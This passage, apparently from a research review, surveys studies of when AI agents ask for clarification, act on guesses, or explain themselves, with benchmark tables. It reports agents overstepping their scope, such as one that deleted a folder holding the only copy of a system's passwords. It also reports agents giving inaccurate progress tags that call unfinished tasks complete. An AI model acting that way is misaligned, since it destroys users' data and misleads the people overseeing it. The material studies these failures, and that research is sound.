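Both papers measure the agent against its mentor, so a careless mentor may produce a careless agent. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. A mentor who is safe but not especially skilled may be enough. According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy's proof covers only tasks with a limited number of states, where the agent can eventually ask about every state.

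## How well language-model agents ask for help

KnowNo gives a robot a calibrated threshold for asking for help. Most language-model agents have no such threshold, so the model decides during a task whether to continue or ask the user a question. This decision matters most when the task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions omit information the agent needs to do what the user wants.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old backup, and the folder contains three backups. A good agent would take four steps:

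1. It notices that "the old backup" could mean any of the three.
2. It judges whether the difference matters. If the files are identical copies, any of them will do.
3. It asks a question that the user can answer and that settles the matter, such as "Do you mean the backup from March, April or May?"
4. It deletes the backup the user names and leaves the other two alone.

A wrong result does not show which of these steps failed, so researchers try to measure them separately. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for programming tasks in *Ambig-SWE*. Models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but interacting with the user about the incomplete ones improved their performance by up to 74%.

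### Noticing that something is missing

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that take several web searches to answer. The questions are mostly in Chinese and contain 463 ambiguous points. The researchers created these by replacing a detail that identified one thing with a description that fits several, or by introducing a factual error. For example, a question might mention a director's film from the 1990s when the director made three that decade. If the agent picks the wrong film, its later searches will also go wrong.

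At each ambiguous point, the agent can search, answer or ask the user. A language model plays the user and gives a clue if the agent asks about the ambiguity.

The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when it was not warned about ambiguity. Under the same condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.8% and Qwen3.6-Max 12.3%. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, Doubao's accuracy rose to 71.4% and Gemini's to 81.0%, so much of the difficulty came from the ambiguity.

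Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 of the ambiguous points.

| What the agent did | Average share of points it got past |
|---|---|
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

An agent that searches repeatedly has often already found several candidates. Tao and colleagues conclude that these agents had noticed the ambiguity but failed to ask about it. Because the agents chose their own behaviour, they may have searched more at the harder points, which could also explain the low success rate.

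The models often detected factual errors more easily, probably because the search results contradicted those errors. But if a description fits several films, the first one the agent finds will look right.

### Judging whether the gap matters

Some missing details make no difference to the result. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, find out which ones matter by running agents without them. They started with tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work in a simulated company, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model divided each instruction into pieces and rated each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. The ratings give each piece a priority for removal:

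priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential file name scores 1 if it is impossible to guess and 0.5 if the agent has some chance of guessing it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each instruction, ran agents on the shortened version several times and sorted the tasks by outcome.

| Result of the runs | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | Outcome-critical | 121 |
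| Some succeeded, and the results varied | Divergent | 94 |
| All succeeded | Benign | 70 |

They discarded instructions that became complete requests for something else once a detail was removed. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users.

The next table shows the share of the 100 tool-use tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, and how often each model asked a question when it could.

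| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores in the first column are perfect because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three models could do. Asking recovered over half of the loss for GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models and slightly less than half for the two Gemini models, but no model returned to its original score.

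The same models behaved differently on software repair. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions.

The kind of missing detail also mattered. Without asking, Opus 4.5 completed 37% of the tool-use tasks when the missing detail was a constraint, such as a budget or a cut-off date, and 92% when it was background knowledge, such as the meaning of a jargon term. An agent that asked about every unfamiliar term would therefore interrupt the user for little benefit. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about its meaning.

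### Asking a useful question and using the answer

A model can ask good questions but be bad at deciding when to ask them. Qwen3.6-Max asked just one question for roughly every 14 DiscoBench tasks, but 94.7% of its questions were accurate. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as many, and 78.6% of them were accurate.

Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for faults in agents' questions. Among runs in which the agent asked a question, the judge found quality problems in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 97% of GPT-5.2's, most often because the agent had combined several questions in one message. Users may prefer this to several interruptions. Poor targeting is a clearer fault, and the judge found it in 35% to 47% of these runs, depending on the model.

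An agent can ask a good question and still fail. In DiscoBench, 91.1% of MiMo-v2.5-Pro's questions were accurate, but only 75.0% of its clarifications got it past the ambiguous point. In LHAW, the judge found that agents had misinterpreted the user's response in 8% to 30% of the runs in which they asked a question.

### Asking now for a later task

An assistant that works for the same person for months may need to know a preference long after the best time to ask about it. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask in advance. They created 20 fictional users with 284 lasting preferences that the users mention only if an agent asks. For example, one user avoids crowded or loud events.

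The agent first handles 568 everyday tasks, during which it can ask the user questions. Then the user goes offline, and the agent faces 284 decisions, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event. Each decision depends on one of the user's preferences. The researchers chose preferences that conflict with what a helpful agent would normally do, so common sense alone would usually give the wrong answer.

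They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, two Gemini models, two DeepSeek V4 models, Qwen3.6-Plus and MiniMax M2.7.

| Condition | Correct decisions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No advice about asking | 15.0–23.7% |
| Prompt suggests asking about lasting preferences | 13.3–32.0% |
| Prompt requires a question in every session | 18.2–32.1% |
| Agent receives the relevant preference | 82.5–96.7% |

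The models could follow the preferences once they knew them, but the suggestion in the prompt did little to help them find out. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most with the suggestion, from 20.1% to 32.0%. It reached 96.7% when given the preferences, so the suggestion produced 11.9 of the possible 76.6 percentage points of improvement, or 15.5%.

When the prompt required questions, seven of the eight models asked roughly one per session, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions matched one of the user's preferences. They applied the preferences they did discover 70% to 87% of the time, so the main difficulty was knowing what to ask.

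The test makes this especially hard. For 28% of the preferences, no earlier task involved the kind of action the preference affects, so the agent had no obvious reason to ask. The preferences also came from a language model, and real people's preferences may be more predictable.

### Coding agents that guess

If a search agent guesses wrong, the user gets a wrong answer. A coding agent may delete the wrong data.

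Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 tasks from routine software operations, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote each task in 32 ways, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about its target, and two levels of possible damage, for a total of 2,208 requests. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions of a task, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

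The agents could run commands without approval. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

| Software and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
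| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

An unclear target did the most harm. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the request named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several things. Yet the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%.

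Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They hardly took into account the harm a wrong action could do, which is part of the earlier calculation of what a question is worth.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent choosing between several candidates has an obvious question to ask, while a vague purpose or a warning of danger doesn't suggest a specific one. The software around the model also had an effect, with Codex-5.1-mini asking three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. This may be because Codex makes it easier to ask, but the researchers did not test that.

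A run in this benchmark ends as soon as the agent asks a question, so the agent never gets an answer. The results therefore understate how useful a cautious agent would be to someone who could reply.

An agent can also do more than the user asked, even when the request is clear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

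Qu and colleagues tested whether agents depend on being told their limits. They wrote 76 pairs of prompts and ran them in Claude Code with three models. The two prompts in each pair were identical except that one included a section headed "Scope of consent".

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the consent section | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
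| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

These handpicked pairs probably exaggerate the typical effect. When the researchers also varied other features of the prompts at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points.

The choice of software mattered more consistently. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 27.7% of the time in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average across the models (74.8% versus 69.9%), but its figures leave out runs that timed out.

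### Warnings, expert help and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that a request may be unclear and that it should ask when necessary. Tao and colleagues tried this with DiscoBench.

| Model | Accuracy without warning | Accuracy with warning | Questions per task without warning | Questions per task with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
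| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% | 38.4% | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 |

With the warning, average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. A score for detecting ambiguity, which is higher when agents ask where they need to and not elsewhere, rose much more, from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. The warning helped agents notice gaps, but they still often failed to reach the right answer.

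Another approach has the agent question its own answer before it consults an expert. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, built an agent called ARIA for the payment service TikTok Pay. It checks whether a user is the same person as someone on a watchlist. For each case, ARIA works as follows:

1. It gives a preliminary answer and its reasons.
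2. It answers a fixed set of questions about that answer, such as what it assumed and whether it knows the relevant rules.
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If its confidence is not high and it has questions left in its budget, it asks an expert and shows them its self-questioning.
5. It saves the expert's guidance with the date and marks older rules that conflict with it as possibly outdated.

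He et al. tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases, 156 of which were true matches. The company's compliance experts answered ARIA's questions. The table shows the results with GPT-4o and a limit of 100 questions.

| Method | True matches found | Non-matches cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks or learns | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Asks at random | 79.5% | 69.9% |
| Asks when its confidence is low | 80.1% | 72.2% |
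| ARIA, asking only for the correct label | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| ARIA without self-questioning | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| ARIA | 83.3% | 74.2% |

Expert help made a large difference, especially when experts could explain rules as well as give the right label. Self-questioning added little, raising true matches by 1.9 points, or three people out of 156.

ARIA also wrongly flagged about 3,000 people while finding 130 true matches. A match typically prevents someone from opening an account, so a human reviewer would still have to check the results. When the limit on questions was high enough not to restrict it, ARIA asked 3,121 questions, found 94.3% of the matches and cleared 88.1% of the non-matches.

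Training could address the problem more directly. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents only for completing tasks encourages them to act when they should ask. They propose rewarding an agent for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when both are clear. The agent should also be more cautious before actions that have widespread effects or are hard to undo. They did not train a model this way.

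Training agents to ask for help would need some tasks where the missing detail is essential and others where agents can work it out, because a model rewarded for every question would learn to ask all the time. LHAW contains both kinds and could be used for this training. Pu and colleagues list training on underspecified tasks as future work.

Developers can also build checks into the software around the model. Ji and colleagues suggest giving the model a tool for asking the user questions, requiring confirmation before irreversible actions, and adding system-level controls that block dangerous commands even if the model issues them. But confirmation helps only if people read the request. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic has described the problem as approval fatigue.

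### How often agents stop in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the ratio at more than two to one on complex tasks.

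The same summary reports that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% with experience, even though they are more likely to let it act without approving each step. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of checking everything in advance.

These figures show that Claude Code asks questions in ordinary use, which the benchmarks alone could not establish. They do not measure how many of the questions were necessary or how often the agent guessed when it should have asked.

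Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its agent interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and usually tells the agent what to avoid, so that it can try something safer without involving the user. These are early figures from the vendor, and they count requests for permission, such as whether the agent may delete a certain branch, rather than clarifying questions, such as which branch the user meant. A user who trusts the agent may approve the deletion without noticing that it has picked the wrong branch.

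### Too many questions or too few

Asking more questions brings diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured how much its questions improved its progress on the tool-use tasks.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
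| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

When the description of the user as very busy was removed, Sonnet 4.5 asked 62 more questions and gained 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, about a quarter as much per question. The model also asked more often when the missing detail was essential, so it had some ability to tell which gaps mattered.

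Whether an agent asks for help too often depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 did only the right thing in 15.4% more of the runs than Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, but overstepped in 19.3% more of them. DeepSeek's readiness to act is better overall only if a mistake does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a success does good. That may be true of formatting a document, but not of deleting a database.

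Some evaluations measure only one side of this trade-off. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores how far an agent's actions go beyond what the user authorised. It explicitly excludes excessive requests for clarification, so an agent that asked about everything and did nothing would not be penalised.

An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response to unclear research requests from asking a question and from showing no awareness of the problem. Stating the assumption suits a draft report, which the user can send back, but an agent should ask before taking an irreversible action.

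Most of these benchmarks also overstate how well asking would work with real people. The simulated users in LHAW and DiscoBench have the missing information and answer immediately. A real person may be away, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. Suppose a search agent gets past 93.4% of ambiguous points when it asks and 56.5% when it guesses, as in DiscoBench. If people gave a useful answer only 60% of the time and the agent guessed otherwise, it would get past 0.6 × 93.4 + 0.4 × 56.5, or about 79%. The advantage of asking over guessing would shrink from 37 percentage points to 22, before counting the user's time or the delay.

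The results may also not hold for the newest models. The most recent models tested include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of the benchmarks includes Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

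## Explaining without being asked

An agent that knows what to do has no reason to ask for advice, but its next action may still alarm the person working with it. It can volunteer an explanation before it acts. None of the four modes covers this case. The agent speaks first, as it does when it asks for advice, but it needs no reply. An explanation given in answer to a question would come too late to prevent the alarm, because users ask only once something has puzzled them.

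In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) started from their own experience developing agents for mixed teams of people and machines. They sometimes saw an agent suddenly turn away from its destination. They almost always suspected a fault, then found that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task. Such false alarms can make people trust an agent less and use it less well.

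### Surprise as the trigger

Gervasio and colleagues sort explanations by purpose. *Inform* explanations answer simple questions such as "Where are you going?" *Prime* explanations give people the reason the agent needs help, so they belong with requests for advice. *Reconcile* explanations address behaviour that conflicts with the user's expectations and work best before the user has seen the consequences.

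To volunteer a Reconcile explanation, the agent predicts what the user expects, compares this with what it is about to do, and explains itself if the difference is large enough. A detailed model of one person's beliefs and goals is hard to build, so Gervasio and colleagues instead use *expectation norms*, common-sense assumptions about what people expect from an agent that shares their goals. They list seven sources of surprise.

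| Source of surprise | What the user expects | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from past behaviour | The agent will act as it did in similar situations | An acknowledgement that the action is unusual, and the reason |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | A description of the situation |
| Limits of the user's knowledge | The agent has the same information as the user | The basis for the decision |
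| Violated preference | The agent will keep to the preferences it was given | An acknowledgement of the violation, and the reason |
| Options with similar effects | The agent will choose the obvious one | The fact that another option is just as good |
| Change of plan | The agent will follow its plan | The new plan and the reason |
| Indirect route | The agent will move towards its goal | The goal and how the agent will get there |

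Their examples come from an imaginary team of drones that fight fires and rescue people. Suppose a drone is flying to Group 4 when a fire near Group 5 starts to grow faster than expected, and the drone decides to rescue Group 5 first. It could work out what to tell its supervisor in three steps:

1. The supervisor has not seen the drone's plan, so the drone assumes they expect it to keep flying towards the same target.
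2. The drone compares this with its new course, which turns sharply away from Group 4. The difference is large, so it decides to explain.
3. The supervisor already knew about both groups and would wonder why the order had changed. The drone therefore reports the new target and adds that the fire near Group 5 is growing quickly.

If the drone had just discovered Group 5, naming the new target might have been enough. In either case, the supervisor can still send the drone to Group 4 and assign another drone to Group 5.

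The second step requires a measure of surprise. The patent application *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020) proposes classifiers for the different kinds of surprise. A classifier receives the action, its context and the agent's reasons, and can estimate the probability that the action will surprise the user. The system explains itself if this probability exceeds a threshold. For example, if the drone kept its target in 96 of 100 similar situations, a simple classifier could estimate a 96% probability of surprise when it doesn't.

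A reinforcement-learning agent may not have a plan, but its interaction data could still reveal some of the same surprises. A low visit count n(s) indicates an unusual situation, and a low share n(s, a) / n(s) indicates a departure from past behaviour. Gervasio and colleagues were also investigating a method that looks for points where slightly altering the agent's path leads to a very different outcome.

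Little evidence supports the framework. In 2017, four people tried to work out what simulated drones were doing, with and without pop-up explanations of certain decisions. All four found the pop-ups useful, but they also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities, which a message about one surprising action does not provide.

The framework is also designed for agents that have a good reason for what they do. Users often find faults because something surprises them, and a reassuring explanation could stop them from investigating.

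### Before or after a failure

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared robots that explain a failure before it happens with robots that explain it afterwards. They filmed a mobile robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a caddy of gearbox parts. In each video, the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin, or the caddy was out of reach. The robot had three versions:

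- The basic version said only that it could not complete its task.
- The reactive version waited until an action failed, then named that action. For example, it said it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it.
- The proactive version continuously checked assumptions about itself and its surroundings. When one no longer held, the robot said so and announced which part of the task it would be unable to do.

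The analysis included 186 people recruited online. Each watched three videos that together covered all three versions and all three problems. After each video, they chose the cause of the failure from a list and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause, bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause, bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
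| Correct cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Explanation helped me understand | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| Explanation came at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

The proactive robot did significantly better than the reactive one on every measure in the table, and 127 of the 186 people preferred its explanations. But its messages also named the cause of the problem, while the reactive robot named only the action that had failed. A robot that said "the bin is empty" after the failure might have helped people identify the cause just as well.

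Even people's ratings of timing depended partly on what the robot said. The basic and reactive robots spoke at the same point, yet people rated the reactive robot's timing significantly higher. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need the robot to say the same sentence whether it spoke before or after the failure.

The participants also could not help the robot, so the study did not test the case where an early warning should be most useful, when a co-worker can refill the bin before the robot gets stuck. A warning can also come too early, because the robot may be able to solve the problem itself. One participant thought a delay made sense if the robot was using it to look for a solution.

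### What the user can still change

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes what users of language-model agents need to know at different times. The table lists these needs and adds what the user can still do at each point.

| Time | What the user needs to know | What the user can still change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | What the agent is about to do | The whole plan | The agent is going to delete old files, including some the user needs |
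| During | What the agent is doing and whether it has met a problem | The remaining steps | The cheapest shop cannot send the goods until next month |
| After | Whether the agent reached the goal and what else it changed | Only what is reversible, plus instructions for next time | The agent booked a flight and also signed the user up for a credit card to get a better price |

Bansal and colleagues base this account on earlier research and their experience of building agents. They recommend that agents get permission before expensive or irreversible actions and perhaps take other actions without asking. Agents should give more detail in advance about steps that would surprise the user than about steps the user expects.

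An agent that carries out dozens of actions in a few seconds leaves its user almost no time to intervene, so the user has to learn about anything serious beforehand.

A self-driving car also has to allow for the time its driver needs to respond. In an example from *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a driver is watching a film when the car reaches unfamiliar roadworks and tells them to stop watching and check the road. The driver takes a quick look and says, "I'm ready," but may have understood the situation or may just be complying. The car has to judge how much time is left and choose whether to keep preparing the driver, ask them to take over or stay in control. An early warning gives it time to check whether the driver has understood.

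*Explainability in Automated Driving* distinguishes two reasons a driver may need an explanation. The car may not behave as the driver expects, or something in the road scene may break a familiar pattern. An agent that monitors only its own behaviour for surprises could miss the second.

### Plans shown in advance

Previewing an agent's plan gives users the most control, provided they can recognise a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plans, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

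He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. They counted this trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating.

Users who got involved could fix faulty plans and correct errors in carrying them out, which improved the results. However, getting involved did not make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that the plans sounded plausible even when wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

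Some faults were hard to see. The agent turned each main step of a plan into a single action, so a step that combined two transactions could lose one of them. A plan to buy euros and sell dollars in one step would look complete to anyone who did not know this rule. The tutorial explained it, but most users of a commercial agent would never hear of such a limitation.

The experiment cannot show how a task's risk affects people's judgement of a plan, because all three high-risk tasks had imperfect plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones.

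Approving a plan may also make users less watchful while the agent carries it out. A preview can counter this by starting with the details that would do the most harm if wrong, such as the amount of a payment and the account it comes from.

### Updates during the work

People seem to like hearing from an agent while it works. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested a voice assistant for cars with 45 people who were also attending to a second task. The assistant either stayed silent until it had the final answer or announced its planned steps and intermediate results. When it gave updates, people found it faster and more pleasant to use, trusted it more and reported a lower workload. These benefits held for tasks of varying complexity.

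Reassuring updates can do harm if they are wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had language-model agents solve problems for simulated telecom customers. Each message to the customer had to end with a tag giving the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct stage by replaying the conversation and checking the customer's account and equipment.

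Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks usually left out the tag. The table shows how often four of the other models gave the right stage. The test could not distinguish the first two stages, so it accepted the tag for either one before the agent acted.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
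| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often put their tags inside a wrapper that the scoring program rejected. The table gives the accuracy of their tags after Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper.

In the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed. A user who saw those tags might worry or step in unnecessarily. The other wrong tags marked the task as complete, which can be more serious. In one run, the agent declared the task complete when a customer's connection had reached 27.5 megabits per second, though the task required at least 200, and the software then stopped the agent.

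GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error, often reporting a finished task as unfinished. The wording of the tag may explain some of these errors. For example, an agent that has handed a customer over to a human colleague has finished its own part, but the customer's problem is still unsolved.

Wang and colleagues conclude that software should not rely only on the model's reports to decide whether to continue or stop. The same caution applies to updates for users, so the software should produce them from its own records where possible, for example by counting the files the agent has opened.

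Assessing its own progress can also distract the agent. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a pilot study on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents completed fewer tasks when prompted to assess their progress before each action. They did better when they first saw examples of past runs, with progress notes written after the outcome was known.

### How often to explain

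Even accurate messages lose their value if there are too many. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages someone's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of updates and misses one about a post that the agent has moved to coincide with a sensitive event, and the post causes a backlash. If the user reads ten updates a day, chosen at random, they are certain to see an important one when there are ten updates, but have only a 20% chance of seeing it when there are 50. Approval fatigue among Claude Code users suggests that messages that require a response may not get much attention either.

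An agent can decide whether to explain by adapting the calculation for requests for advice. It should explain when

s · L > c

where s is the probability that the action will surprise the user, L is the loss if the user is surprised, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a message costs 1 point. The drone's sudden turn has a 90% chance of surprising its supervisor, who might wrongly call it back at a loss of 10. The expected loss is 9, so the drone should explain. If it takes an equally fast but unfamiliar route, the chance of surprise might be 60% and the loss only 1, so an entry in the log is enough. A threshold based on probability alone could treat both cases the same way.

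This calculation covers only the harm done by surprise. An agent should tell the user before it deletes files, even if the deletion would surprise nobody, because the user may want to stop it.

Designers can estimate the stakes in advance. Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026) describes how designers and engineers can review an agent's decisions together and rank them by impact and risk. The ranking helps them choose which decisions the agent should preview and which it should only log. An insurance company's agent might preview its decision to reject a claim but only log that it has read a photo of the damage.

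How often an agent should explain itself also depends on how well the user knows it. *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust* (Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues, 2022) argues that trust is most at stake when people first use an agent and when it behaves unexpectedly. The people Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed similarly preferred an assistant that explains a lot at first and less as it proves reliable, with adjustments for the stakes and the driving situation. But reliability in routine tasks is weak evidence of reliability in rare ones, so an agent that cuts its routine updates should keep its warnings about unusual or irreversible actions.

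An agent can also learn from users' surprise that it failed to predict. Suppose the agent takes an action it considers unremarkable, and the user then shows one of the signs of confusion that Krause and Vossen describe. The agent can explain the action at that point and lower its threshold for explaining similar ones. It should be slower to raise the threshold, because a user who does not react may not have noticed the action.
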